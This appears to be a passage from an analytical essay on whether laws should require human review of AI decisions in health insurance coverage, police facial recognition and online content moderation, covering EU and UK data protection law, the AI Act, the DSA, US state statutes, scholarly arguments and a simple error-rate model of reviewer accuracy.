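# The limits of requiring human review of AI decisions in health care, policing and online platforms

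## What human-review rules require in health, policing and platforms

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines a system's output on a particular case and can change the result. Legislators, regulators and police departments have made it a standard remedy for machine error. For example, an insurer's software may mark a treatment as unnecessary, but only a clinician may refuse it, and a detective has to find other evidence before arresting someone identified through a facial recognition search. A rule firmly requires human review if decisions of a given kind may not take effect, or may not become final, until a person has reviewed them.

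Such rules are common. The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The rules differ considerably in what they demand. Some require a person to be involved before the decision is made, and others only afterward. Many cover only refusals, and few describe what the reviewer has to do. Whether review should be a firm requirement depends on how well people catch machine errors and on which of these duties the rule would impose.

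### Where a person enters

In 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota over care under Medicare Advantage, the private plans that insure older and disabled Americans within the federal Medicare program. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing by the Kansas legislature's research staff, recounts their allegation, still unproven, that the company overrode treating physicians' judgments about necessary care by relying on an AI model that it knew had a 90 percent error rate. The patient's doctor orders the care, the model produces its output, and then someone at the insurer issues the denial. The dispute is about how much weight that person's judgment had compared with the model's output. Another person becomes involved only if the patient appeals. In February 2025 the court let the contract claims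 go ahead and excused the plaintiffs from first exhausting Medicare's appeals process, because many patients might suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

An arrest that begins with a face match involves more people, at least on paper. Under NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the New York police department's published policy, a detective submits a photo of an unknown suspect, called the probe image, with a case number. A trained investigator checks that the purpose is authorized, picks the image and runs the search against arrest and parole photographs. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. The investigator compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, checking features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. Colleagues then review the chosen candidate, and a supervisor gives or withholds final approval. The detective receives a report with a notice that the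 match is not probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. The detective must then find corroborating evidence. If every step happens, at least four people have considered the match before police arrest anyone.

The process for suspending an account is usually much shorter. For example, a shopkeeper in the EU sells through a social media page. A classifier scores several of her posts as fraudulent, and the platform's system suspends her account immediately, without any employee involved. She gets a notice and files a complaint through the platform's internal system, but her page stays down until someone decides in her favor. EU law gives the platform's staff a role only once she complains, and lawyers disagree about whether they must look at her complaint or only at how the complaint system is working.

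The New York procedure is prior review, in which a person examines the case before the decision takes effect. The shopkeeper can get at most review on appeal, which happens only after the affected person contests a decision already in effect. If the platform's staff only check samples of decisions, error rates and the software's rules, they are supervising the system as a whole. This gives the individual a weaker guarantee, because her case may get no human review.

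Data protection law also depends on whether a decision is solely automated, meaning that no person has a meaningful part in it. The word "meaningful" matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the other evidence. A reviewer who always defers to the software has no effect on the outcome, even though they sign the file.

### Data protection law and the AI Act

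Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the broadest of the rules. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A solely automated decision may use sensitive data, including health records and biometric data used to identify someone, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 therefore requires human involvement in the decision by default, and relies on review on appeal where an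 exception applies. Police investigations come under a separate 2016 directive with a similar restriction.

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, this wording would let an organization take a decision outside the article by having an employee click a button.

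The Court of Justice of the EU closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU court whether calculating a score could itself fall under Article 22.

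The Court held that producing a credit score is itself a solely automated decision under Article 22 where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the third condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges were mainly concerned that, under a narrower reading, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it generally does not have the information. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which binds organizations whether or not anyone invokes it.

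A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a human takes the final step. However, the ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", and it concerned two separate organizations, so it is less clear how it applies to a single insurer or hospital whose own staff nearly always accept a tool's output. The Court's concern about circumvention applies easily to that case, but its point about missing information applies less well, because a single organization can usually obtain the information. The EU's data protection authorities offer some help in their guidelines, which discount token gestures and call for review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

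Article 22 still has its original wording, although the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states also resisted. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) presented a compromise that kept the prohibition but clarified in a recital, the explanatory part of the law, that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That would make the contract exception easier to use. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, recorded no further change on this point. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position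 on October 21. Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and negotiations cannot begin without one.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 substituted four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the old Article 22 as repealed there. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This wording appears harder to satisfy with a button-click than the Irish regulator's phrase, but the test matters less because the general prohibition on solely automated decisions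 has gone. An organization may take most significant decisions by machine alone if it informs people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask. The stricter approach survives mainly for sensitive data. A health insurer that decides on medical records by software alone would need the person's explicit consent, or else a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

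The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires providers, under Article 14, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 adds that organizations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Except for biometric identification, described below, neither article requires anyone to examine each output. A hospital could comply by supervising the system as a whole, provided that its supervisors could intervene. The high-risk list covers many police uses, eligibility decisions for public health care, and health insurance pricing, but not content moderation.

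These duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems on the list, but a second amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and Council reached agreement in May 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the law entered into force on July 27. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

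### Health coverage

The American rules on health care focus on insurers. A doctor who consults a diagnostic tool is already a human decision-maker, answerable under licensing and malpractice law. Software could most easily decide alone on coverage, especially in prior authorization, the approval an insurer must give before it covers a treatment. KLRD cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, answered by 93 insurers in 16 states. Among those selling individual major medical insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12 percent to deny them.

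The federal rule for Medicare Advantage, which took effect in January 2024, allows plans to use algorithms in coverage decisions, but a decision on medical necessity must rest on "the circumstances of each specific individual". The rule requires professional review only when a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request. A physician or other professional with expertise appropriate to the service must then review the request before the plan issues its decision. The agency that runs Medicare later proposed additional language on automated systems but left it out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

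State legislatures have passed more rules, though these do not always go further. According to RISE Health's trade summary *AI health insurance laws* (2026), seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, joining six that had acted earlier, for a total of 13. The total excludes Indiana, which RISE Health lists separately because its law concerns only downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower billing code than the one the provider submitted. Illinois, whose law also concerns downcoding, is counted among the seven. The table covers the laws for which the two summaries describe a limit on automated decisions or a human reviewer.

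| Law | In force | Decisions that AI may not take alone |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Passed in 2025 | Denying a claim or prior authorization |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Passed in 2025 | Denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Texas SB 815 | Passed in 2025 | Any adverse decision on medical necessity |
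| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | Denying, delaying or downgrading a prior authorization request |
| Indiana HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | Downcoding a claim |
| Colorado HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | Denying care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | Any coverage decision; adverse ones need a licensed provider's approval |
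| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Adverse decisions |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | Downcoding a claim |

Almost all of these laws let AI approve requests without human review. Iowa's explicitly allows AI to carry out the initial review of a request. Georgia's ban, as RISE Health words it, applies to every coverage decision based solely on software. California's law is ambiguous. One part restricts AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care, while another reserves final determinations of medical necessity to a licensed physician or other competent professional, which on its face would cover approvals as well. Focusing review on denials makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

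The laws also differ in how large a role AI may play in a denial. Nebraska, Iowa and Washington forbid AI as the *sole* basis or means, which allows it to be the main one. Texas forbids insurers to use AI for adverse decisions at all and limits it to administrative support and fraud detection. Utah requires the reviewer's independent medical judgment, and in Georgia the AI's output may never supersede a clinical peer's judgment. Maryland and Alabama rely more on other safeguards. Both require decisions to take account of the individual's medical history. Maryland also lets the state audit the tools, and Alabama requires an annual certification that covers discrimination safeguards and accuracy monitoring.

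State insurance law generally does not govern private Medicare Advantage plans, which are subject to the federal rule, or the health plans that many large employers fund themselves. An employee of such a company in Seattle may have no state right to a human reviewer, despite Washington's statute.

### Policing

The strictest review duty in any of these texts is the AI Act's rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the user of such a system may not act on any identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law may set this check aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so a government can remove it where a false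 match does the most damage. The rule is also covered by the postponement to December 2027.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes. Even then, officers may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. A similar rule for searches of recorded images will take effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties.

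In the United States, individual police departments set many of the detailed rules in their own policies. Under the NYPD's facial recognition policy, revised in February 2026, a possible match is "an investigative lead only" and cannot by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. The department also says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result.

The meaning of that statement depends largely on the word "solely." The policy requires corroborating evidence but doesn't define it, and some kinds of corroboration depend on the match itself. If a detective puts the software's candidate in a photo lineup and a witness picks him out, police formally have two pieces of evidence, but the software selected him because he resembled the culprit. Detroit's rules, which the city tightened in 2024 to settle a wrongful-arrest suit, bar police from making an arrest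 based on a lineup that follows directly from a facial recognition search.

The New York procedure resembles the European two-person check, adding peer review and a supervisor's approval to the first comparison. The policy does not require the first investigator's conclusion to be hidden from later reviewers, whereas the AI Act refers to separate verification. When reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to continue the investigation. Employees can face disciplinary or even criminal penalties for misuse, but the procedure is an internal policy, and a breach does not in itself give the arrested person a legal claim.

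### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 accepts that machines will make most first decisions about content, and regulates what happens afterwards. The volume of content leaves little choice. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman report in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Article 20 requires platforms to run an accessible complaint system for all moderation decisions, from hiding a comment to closing an account, including refusals to remove something. They must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way and reverse decisions that neither the law nor their own policies justify.

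Article 20(6) requires platforms to have "appropriately qualified staff" supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman argue that supervision can be a higher-level task than examining each complaint, though many users would read the article as a firm requirement of human review on appeal. They cite Recital 58, which describes complaint-handling *systems* that are "subject to human review where automated means are used". On their reading, a platform could let software resolve most complaints while experts study representative samples and correct the faults they find.

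The recital favors their view, but the article itself is harder to reconcile with it. The phrase "not solely on the basis of automated means" applies to decisions, and if software resolves a complaint without any employee seeing it, that decision seems to be taken by automated means alone. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Even Griffin and Stallman would treat the shopkeeper's case differently. They suggest that someone who stands to lose all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative, with narrow exceptions for things like spam and duplicate accounts. This is their proposal for applying the Act, which does not itself distinguish between a closed account and a hidden comment.

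### What the texts leave undefined

Time is the least defined element. None of the provisions above sets a minimum time that a reviewer must spend on a case. Under the wording of most state laws, a clinician has reviewed a denial whether they spent ten seconds or half an hour on it. The time limits that do exist encourage faster review. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to answer standard prior authorization requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and the DSA requires platforms to resolve complaints promptly.

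Rules about information tend to concern the software more than the reviewer. California, Colorado and Washington require AI tools to use the individual patient's history or data, but this does not mean that the doctor who signs the denial has to open the patient's chart rather than read the tool's summary of it. In New York, the report the detective receives includes the probe image and the warning about probable cause. The policy does not list the candidate's similarity score, the candidate's rank or the other faces the search returned as part of that report, though any of these might show how weak a match was.

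The rules cover reviewers' competence more fully, at least in health care, where the federal rule and several state laws require a license and expertise in the service at issue. But that expertise is medical, and a cardiologist who knows when a patient needs a procedure may not know when the insurer's model tends to be wrong. The AI Act comes closer to requiring knowledge of the model, since its overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations. The DSA's "appropriately qualified staff" could mean a lawyer, a native speaker of the user's language or an employee with a week's training.

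The rules give reviewers mostly formal authority. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system, and Georgia's law puts the clinician's judgment above the software's. None of the provisions above protects a reviewer whose employer sets an hourly case quota or counts overrides as errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published criteria for effective oversight, but only as guidance. The UK could be the first to adopt a binding definition, because its ministers may specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. Those regulations could require real scrutiny or accept a brief look as enough.

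## The arguments for and against a firm requirement

Lawmakers who require human review rarely state what they want the reviewer to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine jobs that lawmakers may have in mind. A reviewer may be there to correct wrong or biased outputs, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of the person affected, or bear responsibility. The reviewer may also be there to slow the process, show that someone has responded to the risks of automation, preserve a human job, or help people use the software.

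The powers a reviewer needs depend on the reviewer's role. One who is meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who only explains a result needs to understand how the software reached it, but not to change it. One whose role is to take the blame needs no power. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or software should decide, but they warn that professions often defend their own jobs by talking about error correction, which draws attention away from alternatives such as requiring better software.

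### The case for requiring review

The most common argument for a firm requirement is that a person can sometimes notice what is different about an unusual case. A model learns from past cases, so it tends to do worse on kinds that were rare in its data, and it cannot consider facts that nobody gave it. Supporters conclude that someone should check each case before a decision harms anyone. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, goes further and expects people assisted by AI to do better than people or AI alone.

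Software may estimate a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct it. Michigan's unemployment agency had no such check in some of its fraud cases. Without human involvement, its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking wages and tax refunds from those who failed to reply. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. Human review greatly reduced the error rate if the two groups of cases were similar, but reviewers still let through many false accusations.

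The Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, replies that if a model lacks relevant facts, its owners should improve the data. Correcting cases one at a time may even delay that improvement. Improving the data is a reasonable long-term policy, but it doesn't help people whose cases are decided wrongly in the meantime.

A second reason for review is that someone should be answerable for the decision. If a named clinician or officer has to approve it, that person has a reason to examine it, and a court or licensing board knows whom to question. Without such a person, officials can hand difficult decisions to software and avoid responsibility for the results. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility, but only if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. *Humans Outside the Loop*,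 an article on tort law, proposes getting accountability another way, by moving liability from the person in the loop to people outside it. An insurer could then be liable for a wrongful denial whether or not a doctor had signed it.

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. They model it on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The talk *Contestability and Law* traces the same concern to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court sided with a New York man who had lost his welfare payments without a full hearing. On this view, people should be able to answer a decision that takes something important from them. Software considers only the inputs its designers chose, so a person has to hear the objection and be able to act on it.

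This supports review on appeal more directly than prior review. In New York, four police employees may check a face match, but the suspect has no say in their discussions. Ji (2026) similarly complains in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that writing on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the person affected can question the decision.

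Huq tests the argument on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq objects that people with false stories will appeal too, and that a reviewer has no easy way to tell them from people like Taylor. Wealth, knowledge and social class may determine who appeals. Wrongly reversing a decision can also harm others, for example when a benefit goes to someone who did not qualify instead of someone who did. He adds that under many laws only a fixed list of facts is relevant, so a new explanation could not change the outcome.

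That last point does not answer Taylor's complaint, because a fixed rule still needs correct facts, and she was the person most likely to know that the information about her was wrong. The point about unequal access is harder to dismiss. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* suggests letting affected groups contest a system together, which would partly remedy the problem.

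The argument from dignity has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that letting software make a significant decision about a person reduces them to their data, and that respect requires a human to decide. Lee Bygrave, a scholar of data protection law, finds this concern behind the EU's restriction on automated decisions. The weaker version is that review respects people by letting them explain their circumstances or get reasons for the decision. This version therefore relies on the arguments already given.

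Huq doubts that people generally find human decisions more dignified. A powerful stranger may dislike someone, judge them in a few minutes and air their failings in public, while software is at least impersonal. Some patients would probably prefer to have their psychiatric records assessed by software than by an insurance employee. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds that public preference for human decisions may fade. If people differ on whether they want a human to decide, dignity supports a right to ask for a human reviewer more than it supports requiring one for everyone.

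Finally, review slows decisions down. Software makes each additional search or refusal almost effortless, and organizations do more of what is easy. If a person must review every case, a police department cannot act on thousands of face matches a day. Crootof and colleagues note that privacy scholars have long blamed some of the harms of surveillance on its growing efficiency. Huq agrees that a right to a human decision would restrain the state, but thinks the value of the restraint depends on what the state is doing. It would slow benefit payments as readily as mass surveillance. A legislature that wants less surveillance could also cap or ban it.

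### Speed, cost and accuracy

Requiring a person to review every case adds a delay that does harm of its own, since software can decide almost instantly. While a case waits, a patient may go without treatment, a victim's attacker may remain free, or abusive posts may stay up. The requirement delays even the cases that the software would have decided correctly.

Supporters of review can answer that not every decision has to wait. Most of the state insurance laws require a reviewer only for denials, so software can approve care immediately. An easily reversed decision can take effect provisionally while someone checks it. The harm from delay also depends on what happens in the meantime. A patient in a nursing home loses little if coverage continues during the review, but a patient who needs approval for an operation has to wait for the operation.

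One objection to a firm requirement is that reviewers' time is limited. A doctor who spends the afternoon reviewing an insurer's denials is not treating patients. Unless the organization hires more reviewers, each additional case leaves less time for the others, until review becomes nominal, happening on paper but with little chance of changing a wrong result. Huq cites Judge Henry Friendly's observation that every procedural safeguard uses resources, and that at some point the cost substantially outweighs the benefit.

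*Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. AI drafts a recommendation and a human referee reviews it. Referees who agree only have to sign, but if they disagree they have to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. Disagreeing therefore creates extra work in a process designed to save time.

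Scarce reviewers may also end up serving the people with the most influence. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and applies the term to content moderation, where most users get "bulk guesstimates" and a select few get human review.

Organizations that automate save labor on the first decision, and a law could require them to spend part of the savings on review. They could also concentrate review on the cases where it matters most. Huq considers limiting appeals to people whose scores fell just on the wrong side of the threshold, though he doubts that even this would reduce errors overall. The limit would also exclude people whose scores were far from the threshold but wrong, and these may include the unusual cases that review is meant to catch.

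The accuracy objection is that reviewers who are less accurate than the AI may make its decisions worse. Suppose that software makes fewer errors than the available reviewers, and that they cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong. When they override it, they will tend to replace right answers with wrong ones. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) contrasts lawmakers' impulse to require a human with evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including health care. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies in which people combined with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

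Huq treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies also found larger racial disparities. These findings raise doubts about judges' discretion, but they do not directly measure mistakes, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare with. Huq's studies of probation officers are more relevant because they found that officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

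Reviewers can help even if they are no better than the software on average, as long as they have relevant information that it lacks and leave its other outputs alone. Whether they help overall depends on the balance between good and bad overrides. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that a simple contrast between flawed humans and accurate machines leaves out the moral and emotional considerations involved in decisions about people. This objection is strongest when the decision includes a value judgment, such as whether a post is satire or abuse, and weak when the question is whether two photographs show the same man.

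### Huq's case against a general right

Huq makes the most systematic case against a general right to a human decision. He finds that such a right isn't justified by any of four kinds of grounds: accuracy across the population, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. On reasoning, for example, he points out that many human officials give no reasons either, and that ordinary rules, such as seatbelt laws, also rest on statistics about groups. He argues that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. Audits and tests of the whole system would replace a human reviewer in each case.

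Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, similarly concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. His remedy would give people a larger role, involving them before and after the automated decision and in supervising the system.

Huq limits his conclusion to decisions in which the state hands out benefits or uses coercion, which covers the police but not private insurers or platforms. He assumes a high volume of similar cases with enough past data to make good predictions, and he would not use machines for ethical judgments. He also argues that statistics about a population can support a prediction of what someone will do but are a poorer basis for blaming them for a past act, because the statistics would be the same whether or not that person was guilty.

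That distinction matters for facial recognition, which police use to identify who committed a past crime. A face match concerns a particular person, but a search that returns the most similar faces in a database will produce candidates even if the culprit is not in the database.

### The objection from false assurance

A requirement could also do harm by making people trust a system they should have rejected. Green (2022) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on his survey of 41 policies. These were laws, bills, official guidance, and documents about two controversial kinds of risk score in American criminal justice and child welfare. He grouped them by the principle each one emphasized.

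Twenty of the policies Green reviewed restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green thinks these achieve the least, because token human involvement can satisfy their wording and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government uses. Fourteen emphasized human discretion. The remaining seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely, though they suggested that reviewers should understand how the software works, be free to disagree with it and consider all the relevant information.

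Green found little evidence that people can do what human review policies require. They are bad at judging whether a particular output is correct, so they accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. People also struggle to weigh a risk score against other considerations, because seeing the score leads them to give risk more weight, often without noticing. However, Green mentions that staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of its errors.

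Green says that requiring human review legitimizes faulty systems because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the reviewer instead of fixing the problem. In his view, officials who do not trust software to decide without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that a score serves no purpose unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

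The human reviewer may take the blame when an AI system is wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's vendors blamed the investigators, and the police chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy a system that, by the chief's own estimate, was wrong 96 percent of the time.

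The researcher M.C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to the human in the loop.

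Wilson and colleagues call reassuring language about human involvement "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Legal exemptions can encourage it. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to add a human in name only.

This is a serious objection to relying on review as the main safeguard. It is less convincing as a reason to abolish review, because removing the reviewer would not make anyone examine the software more carefully. Green does not want software to decide alone, and would have agencies show that review works before they adopt a system. His evidence that the rules legitimize bad systems consists largely of what courts, agencies and vendors have said in defense of those systems, which does not show how many of them officials would have rejected if no reviewer had been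 available.

### What survives if reviewers are often wrong

Some reviewers fail by accepting nearly every AI decision, and others by intervening often but in the wrong cases. The argument for requiring review is different for each failure.

| Reason for review | Reviewer accepts nearly everything | Reviewer often overrides correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Fails | Fails, and review may add errors |
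| An answerable person | Becomes a crumple zone | Holds if the reviewer had time, information and real authority |
| Being heard | Fails, because objections change nothing | Holds in part, with an unreliable result |
| Dignity, stronger version | Doubtful, because the software in effect decides | Holds |
| Friction | Holds only if review takes time | Holds |

The argument that human review slows decisions down depends least on the reviewer's accuracy, but a reviewer who clicks through a case in five seconds barely slows anything down. An inaccurate reviewer may still be able to explain a decision, but the explanation must give the real reasons. A reviewer who does not know why the software refused a claim can only make up a plausible explanation afterward.

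The objections that review is slow and expensive apply however accurate reviewers are, though the delay and expense are easier to accept if review prevents many serious errors. The objection that reviewers make decisions less accurate does not apply to nominal review, because a reviewer who changes nothing does not make the software's decisions worse. Nominal review still costs money and gives false assurance, with almost no benefit.

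### A denial of care, an arrest and a removed post

The argument for requiring human review before a denial of care is fairly strong. A patient may get worse before an appeal succeeds, and limiting review to denials lets software approve other requests without delay. The treating doctor has usually examined the patient and already disagrees with the software, so a reviewer could probably obtain useful information. However, clinicians' time is expensive, and an insurer's reviewer who reads only the software's summary may add nothing. The delay caused by review also matters in urgent cases, because a patient cannot appeal until the insurer refuses the request.

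An arrest harms the suspect immediately, and later release does not undo the harm. Police generally cannot ask suspects for their side before arresting them, so review on appeal comes too late and any protection has to come before the arrest. Friction is also more valuable here than in the other two fields because the state is using force. But the accuracy objection applies to the way police often check a match. If the software compares faces better than officers do, another look at the same photographs may add little. Independent evidence, such as phone records placing the suspect in another city, adds information the software did not have. Immediate danger to a victim may justify faster action, but urgency does not make a face match more reliable.

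Removing a post is usually the easiest of the three decisions to reverse, and platforms make far more of these decisions than hospitals or police forces do. If moderators had to review every removal first, abuse would stay online while they worked through the queue, and they would have less attention for difficult cases. Review on appeal therefore seems a better general rule, even though moderation often depends on irony or local context that a person may understand better than an AI system. Closing a shopkeeper's account is more like denying care, because she may lose her income while she waits for a review. Some ordinary posts are also urgent, such as a notice about a protest, which is of little use if it is restored after the protest.

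## When review lowers the error rate, and what it costs

Three rates determine whether reviewers make an AI system's decisions more accurate. The AI gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share w of the correct outputs. The wrong decisions left after review are the AI errors the reviewer missed plus the new ones the reviewer introduced:

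error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review helps only if this is lower than e, which simplifies to:

e > w / (c + w)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct outputs. The break-even point, the AI error rate above which review helps, is then 0.05/0.55, or 9.1 percent. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, review lowers the error rate slightly, to 9.5 percent. If the AI is wrong in only 2 percent, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 5.9 percent, because there are 49 correct outputs to wrongly override for every error to correct. At that level, a reviewer who catches half the errors would lower the error rate only by overriding fewer than about one in 98 correct outputs.

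The formula assumes that changing a wrong output makes it right. That holds for yes-or-no decisions, but a reviewer choosing among many diagnoses may replace one wrong answer with another. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, therefore calculate the change in accuracy as the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of correct answers made wrong, divided by the total number of cases. They tested AI checkers, not people, on mathematics questions, and found that accuracy fell when a weaker model could overrule a stronger one fairly easily.

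A reviewer can catch more errors by being more suspicious, but this also spoils more correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a signal detection problem, in which c is the hit rate and w the false-alarm rate. In the standard version of that model, a reviewer as good at telling right from wrong as the one above, but less inclined to intervene, might correct 25 percent of errors and spoil 1 percent of correct outputs, which would lower the break-even point to just under 4 percent. A more suspicious reviewer with the same ability might correct 79 percent and spoil 20 percent, which would raise the break-even point to about 20 percent. An employer who counts only the errors caught would prefer the more suspicious reviewer.

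Researchers often measure only c. In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If they caught 30 percent and the AI got 5 percent of messages wrong, review would add more errors than it removed once physicians spoiled more than 1.6 percent of the good messages. Regulators may know even less. Talia Gillis of Columbia Law School points out in ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022) that under most rules the algorithm is tested by itself, even where a person has to make the final decision. Such tests can estimate e, but not c or w.

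### When some mistakes do more harm

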